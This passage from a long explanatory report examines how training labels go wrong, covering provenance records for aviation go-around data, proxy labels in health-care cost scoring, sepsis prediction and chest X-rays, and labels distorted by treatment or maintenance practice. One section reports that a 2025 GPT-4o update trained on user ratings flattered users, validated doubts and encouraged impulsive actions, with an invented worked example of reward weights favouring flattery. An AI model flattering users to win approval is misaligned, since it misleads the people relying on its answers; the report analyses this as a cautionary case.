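Frankfurt's higher recall may be partly due to an operational artefact. Its runway 07C had 162 go-arounds in 4,441 approaches, or 36 per 1,000, while the other runways had about two to four per 1,000. Hernández and colleagues suspect that the software sometimes assigned the wrong runway, because Frankfurt has three parallel runways close together. They left the data unchanged, reasoning that a model must be robust to errors.

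But these errors may not be evenly spread between landings and go-arounds. The software works out the runway from the aircraft's position and direction, at touchdown for a landing and at the last point before the climb for a go-around. An aircraft still in the air is harder to place than one on the ground because it may be almost in line with two neighbouring runways. The software then measures how far the aircraft was from the centreline of the assigned runway. At Frankfurt, this deviation at 4 miles influenced the model more than any other input. A go-around assigned to the wrong runway would seem to have been off-centre all along, so the model could "predict" it from an error that arose only because the aircraft went around. That error would be absent in live use.

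At the usual rate, 07C would have had about 15 go-arounds, so the problem could affect nearly 150 of Frankfurt's 1,318. Even if the model had caught every one of these, removing them would lower recall only to about 36 per cent, so most of the gap with Munich would need another explanation. Retesting the model without 07C would show how much the artefact contributes.

### What a provenance record should hold

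Reconstructing this took a 69-page project report, and most datasets come with less documentation. A provenance record keeps the same information beside each label. For driving data, Connected Automated Driving's *Data and metadata description* defines provenance as the conditions of collection and the way people stored, cleaned, processed and aggregated the data. JARVIS (2026), a white paper on creating datasets from a European project that developed digital assistants for aircraft, air traffic control and airports, lists traceability among the key requirements and recommends version control. It also treats maintenance as part of a dataset's life, which implies that the provenance record has to be updated after the first model is trained.

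For a single go-around label, the record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current label | Go-around |
| Source system | ADS-B archive, Munich, raw file for 12 March 2019 |
| Time of event | 14:32:10, start of climb |
| Time of entry | 14:32:14, receiver's clock |
| Labelling rule | Flight-phase rule, version 1.3, run on 9 February 2022 |
| First assigned by | Software, as "landing" |
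| Confidence | Low; speed trend just under the threshold |
| Corrections | 2 March 2022: analyst viewed the track and changed the label |

The two times matter most for records that people write. In the pump log, a separate field for the time of repair would have exposed the two-day delay. Entry times also show what was known at the moment of prediction. SafeOPS attaches the nearest weather report to each approach. Reports come every half hour, so the nearest could have been issued several minutes after the aircraft passed the 4-mile point, too late for a live system to use in its prediction.

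Recent railway research goes furthest in storing such details. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (Maurischat, Bešinović and Färber, 2026) collects published mathematical models for rescheduling trains after a disruption. Its labels describe parts of these models, for example that a constraint keeps a minimum distance between trains, so they come from scientific papers rather than logs of train movements. For every label, it stores the value, whether a rule, a trained classifier or a person assigned it, how confident the assignment was, and which versions of the vocabulary, classifier and document collection were used.

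Each label carries its source and version because the system learns from its own output. Rules label the clear cases and leave the rest unlabelled. A classifier trained on those labels then proposes labels for the remainder. The system accepts a proposal automatically if the confidence is high and no rule conflicts with it. Otherwise, it sends the proposal to a person. Accepted labels go into the training data for the next round, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. If a classifier is faulty, the developers can use the recorded sources and versions to find every label it added and restore an earlier state. They also log human corrections as separate events instead of overwriting the old value.

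The design is sensible, but Maurischat and colleagues have not yet reported how accurate the labels are or how many came from each source. It also needs additions for operational data, because events such as leaks and landings occur at particular times, unlike published equations.

SafeOPS shows another reason to store each label's source. Because go-arounds are rare, the project generated artificial ones with a standard method that blends the readings of real ones. It got the best results when go-arounds in the training data numbered about 5 per cent of landings. At Munich, where the real figure is 0.35 per cent, that would make more than nine in ten of the go-arounds used in training artificial. Each is labelled "go-around" but corresponds to no real flight, so no one can check it against a track. Without a source field, an analyst might waste time looking for the track, or include the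 artificial go-arounds when estimating how often crews go around.

### When the rule changes halfway

The version number in a record matters because a change to the labelling rule can change the labels. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports 646 go-arounds in 227,044 approaches at Munich, using a "refined data pipeline". The earlier version of the pipeline had found 773 in 219,488. The go-around rate therefore fell from 3.5 to 2.85 per 1,000 approaches. If both datasets cover the same months, the difference comes entirely from processing.

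Suppose someone labelled January to June with the old software and July to December with the new. With 60,000 approaches in each half-year and no change in how crews fly, the labels would show about 211 go-arounds in the first half and 171 in the second. A safety analyst might report a 19 per cent improvement. A model could also learn the difference from the week of the year, which was the most influential input in SafeOPS's Munich model. There is no sign that SafeOPS mixed software versions, and winter weather is a plausible reason for the week to matter. But a model trained on mixed labels would give the week the same importance, and its test score would not reveal why, because the test labels would contain the same mid-year drop.

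When a labelling rule changes, the remedy is to relabel all the raw data with one version of the rule. SafeOPS made this possible by never overwriting its raw files and by keeping its labelling code under version control. Users of the old labels also need to know about the change. The Research Data Alliance (RDA) recommends telling a dataset's users how significant each revision is. For example, removing a fifth of the positive cases is a more significant revision than correcting a spelling.

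A change in the original coding is harder to repair. Suppose the factory replaces its maintenance system in July, and the new menu adds "seal leak" as a separate choice. A rule that looks for "seal leak" finds none before July, so a model trained on its labels learns that pumps never leaked before then. Rerunning the rule doesn't help, because technicians had recorded leaks as "mechanical, other", which doesn't distinguish them from other faults. The engineer can merge the new categories back into the old one, use only the data since July, or pay someone to read the old comments. A change in habit has the same effect, for instance when a supervisor starts insisting that technicians log every drip. That doesn't change any version number, so the provenance record would have to include a note from someone who knew about it.

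### What provenance can prove

With good provenance, an auditor can trace any label back to the raw record, the rule and the person or program that produced it. Aviation regulators ask for this kind of traceability. It also lets developers repeat the labelling exactly, and if they discover a fault in version 1.3 of a rule, they can find every label that version produced.

A provenance record cannot establish that a label is right. Two flights that go through the same software on the same day have records that differ only in the details of the flight, even if one label is correct and the other is not. Repeating the process reproduces both labels. A confidence value cannot establish correctness either, because it comes from the same rule or classifier as the label. Maurischat and colleagues therefore keep a separate set of examples labelled by people and score the system against it after every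 round. They plan to measure how closely those people agree, since human labels can also be wrong.

SafeOPS had much of what it needed to track provenance, including untouched raw data and versioned code. But Beller and colleagues acknowledge that the project had not set formal data quality requirements, and they call setting them the most important task for any further work. For the go-arounds on runway 07C, a complete provenance record would identify the rule that assigned the runway and the point on the track where it did so. Someone would still have to look at the track or ask the tower to find out which runway the crew was approaching.

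## Labels that record a substitute for what matters

A proxy label records something measurable in place of the quantity that matters. Flight records, for example, accurately give the altitudes flown, but these aren't always the most efficient ones. A label can be a proxy even when it comes from a reliable source, has a complete provenance record and contains no copying errors.

A model trained on a proxy learns to predict the proxy, and if the test labels record the same proxy, the test score won't reveal the substitution. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), whose examples include actuarial work, warns that predicting a recorded target well doesn't show that it is the right target.

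Many proxies can be identified by asking whether the label would change if people worked differently but the world stayed the same. If controllers began assigning lower levels, for example, the recorded altitudes would fall even though the most efficient altitudes had not changed. The output of a weight-on-wheels switch does not depend on working habits, because the switch closes whenever it is under load.

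Whether a label records what matters depends on what the model is for. If controllers ordered more go-arounds, SafeOPS would find more in its tracks. This is correct for a tool that warns of go-arounds, since more aircraft would be climbing away, but the same label would fail as a measure of unstable approaches.

### Health-care cost as a label for need

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

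*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with a main sample of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital used the tool to help select patients for a programme meant for those with the greatest need for care, but the developers had trained it to predict health-care costs. It used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

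If the score, *R*, measured need, Black and White patients with the same *R* would have the same average health, *H*. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 for White patients.

The averages for the whole sample show how this can happen. Care for Black patients cost more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for White patients, but Black patients also had more chronic conditions, with an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20. The cost per condition was therefore about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. This comparison is crude, because some conditions cost far more than others, but it agrees with Obermeyer and colleagues' explanation that unequal access to care leads the health system to spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A model that predicted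 cost perfectly would reproduce that difference.

The researchers calculated that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase shows how much the choice of label mattered, but it assumes closing the gap in illness at equal scores, which a model retrained on another label would not necessarily do. Healthcare Dive reported that they suggested predicting a measure of health instead, such as the number of active chronic conditions. According to NIHCM, they tried several alternative models and judged each by how much it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

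A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it is still partly a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after a clinician has diagnosed it. If poor access to care also leaves more conditions undiagnosed among Black patients, the true gap is wider than 4.8 against 3.8. Laboratory results are less exposed to this problem because they don't depend on anyone's choice of diagnosis code, although someone still has to order the test. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 6.4 per cent for Black patients and 5.9 per cent for White patients.

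Need is itself a substitute. The programme exists to help patients, so the ideal label would be how much each patient would gain from joining. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems simply assume that the neediest patients gain the most. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that decision-makers often care about a counterfactual quantity, which here is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it. No patient's record contains both, so the difference has to be inferred using knowledge from outside the dataset.

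Cost is the right label for some other jobs. An insurer deciding how much money to hold in reserve needs to forecast spending, which is partly determined by unequal access to care. *From Data to Wisdom* notes that the tool in the 2019 study was for managing patients' health, not for pricing insurance. Even entirely accurate cost data could suit pricing insurance but not managing health.

### Sepsis, or a doctor's suspicion of sepsis

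Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns staff of sepsis before they notice it themselves. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports an explanation by Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan of how Epic made the labels. Epic counted a case as positive if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Both labels can therefore change with hospital practice even when the patients are no different. If a hospital told its coders to look harder for sepsis, the number of positive cases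 would rise, and if it told doctors to order antibiotics sooner, the recorded onsets would move earlier.

Singh and colleagues evaluated the model in 2021 on close to 40,000 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the US health agencies' and excluding scores that came after a clinician had intervened. They reported an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and Singh and colleagues did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

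The model's inputs made the problem worse because they included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the model raises its score. Researchers call this label leakage. It happens within a single example, whose inputs show that somebody already knows the answer, rather than between training and test sets. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan says she suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

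Wiens's team measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). They scored the model three times on the same patients, each time with an earlier cut-off. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 84.8 per cent of the sepsis cases, the patient had such an order before meeting the formal criteria.

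| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Leakage explains only part of the last drop. Early in a stay the record contains less information of every kind, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of that drop reflects dependence on what clinicians had done. The split hardly matters to a hospital, because Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance before treatment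 began, when a warning would have been most useful.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022 and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. That definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. For predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it was still 0.80 to 0.90.

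This is a large improvement, so the 2024 result applies only to the first version. As of August 2025, however, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used that version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show how much the label still matters. They ran the new version at a Massachusetts hospital group without showing clinicians its scores, and compared its output with three official definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 visits.

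| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital could more than double its apparent number of sepsis cases by changing the definition. The model also had a higher AUROC on SEP-1 labels than on the Sepsis-3 labels it was trained on, so AUROC depends on which patients count as positive as well as on how good the model is.

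Dutta and colleagues also repeated the pre-treatment analysis. Under Sepsis-3, they found no loss of AUROC when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they count Sepsis-3 as starting at the culture or the antibiotics, so the ordinary analysis had already excluded nearly all predictions made after those orders. Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order did lower the AUROC, to 0.75. But precision rose, which suggests that the restricted group was sicker overall, and it is harder to rank patients who are all ill. The four-system study is better evidence that the new version isn't merely copying clinicians' orders.

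In both studies, the labels still depended on clinicians' decisions. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it, an infection counts as suspected only if someone orders a culture and the patient receives antibiotics. Suppose 20 patients on a ward have sepsis, and the staff treat 16 and overlook four. The labels show 16 cases, so a model that flags all 20 is scored as raising four false alarms, while one that flags only the 16 gets a perfect score. Yet the four overlooked patients would have benefited most from an alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated sepsis. So the new version can often anticipate which patients clinicians will come to suspect, with a median lead of one to seven hours depending on the hospital. That is useful if it leads to earlier treatment, but it is not evidence that the model finds cases clinicians would miss.

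Even for cases that the labels capture, the usual scores can overstate a model's performance. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each hospital stay. When they evaluated repeated predictions throughout the stay of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

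### Collapsed lungs that somebody has already treated

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. A useful classifier would find cases that nobody has noticed yet, and those patients have no drain.

The classifiers learned from large public datasets. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes two: CheXpert, with 224,314 images from 65,240 patients, and NIH-CXR14, with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. In both cases, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. A positive label therefore means that the software found a pneumothorax in the report.

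Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and that doctor may already know about a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A follow-up report might say only that nothing has changed since yesterday, so software that extracts labels from reports would find no mention of the pneumothorax. Even software that reads the reports correctly may not produce the best labels for training. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) tested a program that detected 99.7 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in a set of reports and wrongly reported one in 0.9 per cent of the others. A classifier trained on the program's labels had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.934 for one trained on manual labels from several readers. A classifier trained on the NIH images scored 0.728 on the same test, although some of that gap may come from differences between the hospitals' patients and equipment.

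The drain is a separate problem. A patient with a drain may still have a partly collapsed lung, so the label "pneumothorax" can be correct. But a plastic tube is easier to detect than a faint line at the edge of a lung, and a model is scored the same whichever it uses. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) deliberately creates this situation with training data in which a drain appears in 75 per cent of the images with a pneumothorax and 25 per cent of the images without one. A model could be right on three quarters of these images by answering "pneumothorax" whenever it detects a drain, without examining the lung. On the study's test images, where drains are equally common in both groups, the same rule would be right half the time and would miss every untreated pneumothorax, because those images show no drain.

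Chest tubes helped real classifiers detect pneumothorax, though the classifiers also used other features. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) presented a system that did about equally well on X-rays with and without chest tubes, which they said earlier work had not achieved. The system outlines the lungs, then classifies the image with particular attention to the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It also detects chest tubes. They used it to find cases that radiologists had missed in a large collection of X-rays, which is much closer to the intended task than scoring well on a public dataset.

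The shortcut persists partly because the datasets don't record treatment. CheXpert has no labels for drains, so for *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* two data science students with no background in medical imaging marked them by eye until they had 300 positive images with drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports the same gap in the NIH data and fills it with labels from a second model, trained to detect drains, that was 97.1 per cent accurate on test images. A "drain present" field in the original data would have let any developer compare patients with and without drains.

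Asking about changed practice identifies only part of this problem. If radiologists adopted a form with a compulsory box for pneumothorax, the labels would change even though the patients' lungs had not, so the labels are a proxy. But the drain would still be a problem if every label were true. Developers also need to ask whether their positive examples are the kind of cases the tool will have to find.

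### Thumbs-up as a label for a good answer

User ratings are operational records too, and they are plentiful. OpenAI used them in an update to GPT-4o, a language model then used by many ChatGPT users. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

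OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them using several reward signals, and an adjustment makes highly rated responses more likely. The rating acts as a label because it defines a good answer. A sepsis model trained on past records can't change which of those patients have the label, but a language model writes the answers that are rated, so training pushes it towards whatever wins approval.

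The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The buttons recorded whether a user liked an answer, but OpenAI also wanted answers to be correct, helpful and safe. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving user ratings slightly more weight could change which answer scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and user ratings 0.3, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.62. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64, even though the answers and their ratings are the same.

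The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. This trial therefore repeated the substitution made in training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

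The case is limited evidence against user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. But the ratings do fail the test of changed practice, because many would have been different if OpenAI had collected them a week later, after people had acted on the advice, even with the same answers.

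After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user metrics looked good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better label, but it is slower to collect and still a proxy, because a user may stay satisfied for years with wrong advice.

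### When a proxy is good enough

Developers sometimes choose proxies carelessly, but they also have practical reasons to use them. Nobody can measure a patient's need for care directly, and nobody can observe a programme's benefit to one person at all. Other quantities can be measured, but only too late. Singh remarks that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but are often unsure during the illness. Proxies also make large studies possible. Wong and colleagues concede that physician review is the best standard for sepsis, but automated labels let them apply one definition to more than 200,000 visits. Prohibiting proxies would exclude most of the models described here, including the useful ones.

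The size of the ratio between a proxy and the quantity it stands for matters less than whether that ratio varies. Suppose a patient's cost is *k* times their need. If *k* is the same for everyone, ranking patients by cost gives the same order as ranking them by need, whatever the value of *k*. If *k* also varies at random between patients, the ranking gets noisier but favours no group. The ranking favours one group over another when *k* differs between groups that the model has to compare. At the crude figures of $6,300 per condition for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients, a Black patient would need about 1.4 times as many conditions as a White patient to reach the same cost. A developer defending a cost label would have to show that *k* doesn't differ between groups, and can't do so from the accuracy of the cost predictions.

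That requires some other measure of the true quantity, though only for a sample. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision software before deployment, sets three conditions for a measure of need:

- It must not be a function of the training label or of the features used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need and not of how much care people use.
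- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

The framework then sets a minimum rank correlation of 0.70 between the model's scores and this measure. If the verdict depends on which measure the evaluators choose, they should obtain a more independent one, but they don't automatically have to stop deployment. By these conditions, hospital admissions would be a bad check on a model trained on cost, because people who struggle to see a doctor may be missing from both. Examining randomly chosen patients would be a much better check.

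A proxy may also be adequate for a narrower job than developers first gave it. OpenAI still considers its rating data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A rating only has to be right fairly often to be useful for flagging conversations for someone to review. Using it as a reward signal is far more demanding, because it has to remain a good measure of quality while training pushes the model to find answers that maximise it.

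The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, recommends stating the ideal target before working with any data. For the care programme, that might be "the patients whose health would improve most with extra nursing". A model can't be trained on this description directly, but a reviewer can use it as the written requirement for judging cost, diagnoses or test results as substitutes. For the sepsis model, the target might be "patients who have sepsis, whether or not anyone has noticed". To check the labels against that target, physicians would have to read the charts of some patients who received neither cultures nor antibiotics, because any missed cases would be among them.

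## Labels changed by intervention or by who was checked

A model can learn the wrong thing from labels even when every entry in the record is accurate. If someone notices that a patient is in danger and prevents the harm, the record correctly shows a safe outcome, and if a component is never examined, the record correctly shows that nobody found a defect. Both labels partly reflect what people did, but a model trained on them learns the result as a property of the patient or the component.

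### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one rule assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients.

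In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, as Caruana noted in a 2017 talk. The recorded outcomes could all be correct, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how likely a patient is to die without intensive care, and most of the asthmatic patients had received it.

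A short formula shows the size of the effect:

recorded risk = (1 − *t*) × untreated risk + *t* × treated risk,

where *t* is the share of the group that gets the treatment. Take a group whose risk of death is 20 per cent untreated and 5 per cent treated (the figures are invented). If doctors treat 90 per cent of the group, its recorded risk is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 per cent. Patients in a comparison group have an untreated risk of 10 per cent and never get the treatment, so their recorded risk is 10 per cent. A model trained on these outcomes ranks the more vulnerable group as the safer one.

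The order flips once doctors treat more than two thirds of the vulnerable group, so the labels become more misleading as doctors get better at recognising danger. If a hospital followed the model and stopped treating the group, deaths would rise from 65 to 200 per 1,000 patients.

An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the test patients received the same care. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell how many similar patterns the networks had learned without anyone noticing.

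Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve, but this helps only if the doctor knows enough medicine to find a curve suspicious. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843). It again showed asthma lowering the risk, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it as well. The researchers suspected that patients with these other two conditions also got earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

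As with the health-care cost label, whether the pattern needs correcting depends on how the model is used. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the original model is correct for insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Averted conflicts and early replacements

When two aircraft are converging, an air traffic controller tells one of them to turn or change level, and the radar tracks then show them passing at a safe distance. A developer who labels each encounter by the closest distance between the aircraft will label this one "safe".

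In an invented example, a certain kind of crossing leads to a loss of the required separation in 30 per cent of cases if nobody acts and in 0.1 per cent if a controller does. Controllers act in 98 per cent of cases, so the recorded risk is about 0.7 per cent. That is lower than the 1 per cent risk of a mild encounter that controllers leave alone.

Developers can partly reconstruct what would have happened without an air traffic controller's instruction. If they know when the controller gave it, they can extend both aircraft's tracks from that moment and calculate how close the two would have come. They also need the flight plans, because an aircraft that was about to turn anyway may never have been in danger.

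Replacing a part before it fails hides the failure in much the same way, and the effect on the labels depends on the labelling rule. In *Pneuma*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a dataset of 71,451 airline flights for predicting faults in bleed air systems, which supply aircraft with compressed air. They took documented faults from maintenance logs and labelled the 100 flights before each one as "warning". Flights are labelled "normal" only if they fall outside the window from 500 flights before any documented fault to 50 flights after it. The remaining flights get neither label.

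The wide margin is sensible because nobody knows exactly when a valve began to deteriorate. But the rule works backwards from documented faults, so if a technician replaces a worn valve at a routine check and the log mentions no fault, the preceding flights can count as normal even though the valve was in its worst condition. If a valve fails suddenly, the rule makes the opposite error and labels 100 flights without symptoms as "warning". Lin and colleagues found that even strong models struggled with subtle signs of faults, and labels like these may be part of the reason.

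Counting every replacement as a failure would mislabel some minor faults. *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (2021) describes an analyst who fears that a minor fault is severe and orders a replacement, which makes the component look close to failure in the record.

### Parts removed with no fault found

Maintenance records are convenient fault labels because each removal has a date and usually a part number. *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID* (2022) describes a public dataset of small-aircraft flights built on the assumption that every unplanned maintenance record means a part wore out early.

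Wang, Puigh and colleagues at Boeing are more sceptical. In *Lessons Learned from Aircraft Component Failure Prediction using Full Flight Sensor Data* (2023), they point out that airlines also remove parts to upgrade or clean them, swap them between positions, or use them on another aircraft. Even when a technician removes a part because of a suspected fault, it may pass every test in the repair shop and be returned as "no fault found".

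A "no fault found" result can mean either that the part was sound and the report was mistaken, or that the part was faulty and the shop failed to detect it (Pelham, 2020, *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*). Pelham and colleagues estimated that between 7 and 20 per cent of a set of maintenance work orders were no-fault-found cases, depending on the method. Three methods together identified 23.7 per cent, more than any one of them alone, so they did not all identify the same jobs.

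Technicians working under time pressure often send sound parts to the shop. Aviation Today's *Avoiding NFF* (2005) quotes an industry source who says that line maintenance may remove two units to cure one fault, so one of them is likely to come back with no fault found. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) likewise reports that when a system with several computer chips fails, engineers may send the whole group to the manufacturer, including chips with no defect. Manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of the returned chips in that study. Some of those chips may still have been defective, because some defects are very hard to trigger on a test bench. The figure also applies only to chips that engineers chose to return for deeper analysis.

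Deleting doubtful cases can introduce a new error. The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes daily records of its hard drives, and some drives that it marked as failed later reappear in service. The records don't give a reason. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) compared three ways of treating these drives. Stopping the analysis at the first failure mark and counting every mark as a failure gave almost the same results. Excluding the drives removed only drives with failure marks, and lowered the estimated failure multiplier of one drive model by 27 per cent.

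#### Repair histories at Google

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can use repair records without treating each repair as proof of a fault. It describes a model at Google that diagnoses broken machines in data centres. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. When a machine fails its tests, technicians try a repair and retest it, repeating this until it passes.

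The repair history records which repairs the technicians made and whether the next test passed, but not which part was faulty. If technicians reseat a processor and replace a cable on the same visit, and the machine then passes, the training data label both actions as successful even if only the cable was bad. Records of other repairs may help distinguish the effects of the two actions, but only if technicians sometimes do one without the other.

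Google therefore trains the part of the model that identifies faulty components on a smaller set of expert-labelled cases, which takes many months to build for each type of machine. It uses the repair histories to predict what technicians are likely to do and whether a given action will be followed by a pass. In production, the system cut downtime by 18.3 per cent on machines with graphics processors. This is good evidence that the diagnoses are useful, because downtime doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which part was faulty.

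#### Reading the notes and comparing records

Technicians' free-text notes can help where the coded fields are inadequate. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to read 16,316 maintenance records from 280 turbines. All the records were coded as corrective or predictive jobs, but some of the notes described routine servicing, inspections or upgrades. The workflow accepted a failure label for 71.5 per cent of the records. The researchers checked a sample of 800 against the source text and approved 94.8 per cent of the codes for the affected system, but only 77.5 per cent of the failure results. The notes seem to show where a technician worked more reliably than what had gone wrong.

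Another approach is to require agreement between records. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) accepts a fault only if at least two of three sources support it: operators' logs, fault codes from the machines' controllers, and maintenance records. If the sources erred independently, and each captured 80 per cent of real faults and reported a false fault in 5 per cent of healthy periods, the rule would capture about 90 per cent of real faults and accept a false one in about 0.7 per cent of healthy periods. But operators may log a fault because the controller displayed a code, in which case the two records reflect a single observation. A fault that nobody noticed may also be missing from all three sources.

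### Faults that nobody looked for

If an inspection always finds a defect that is there, and inspectors choose components without regard to their condition, then

recorded rate = true rate × chance of being checked.

Two types of component might each have defects in 10 per cent of units, while inspectors check 80 per cent of the first type and 20 per cent of the second. If developers label every unchecked unit "sound", the data show defect rates of 8 and 2 per cent, and a model learns that the first type is four times as likely to be defective.

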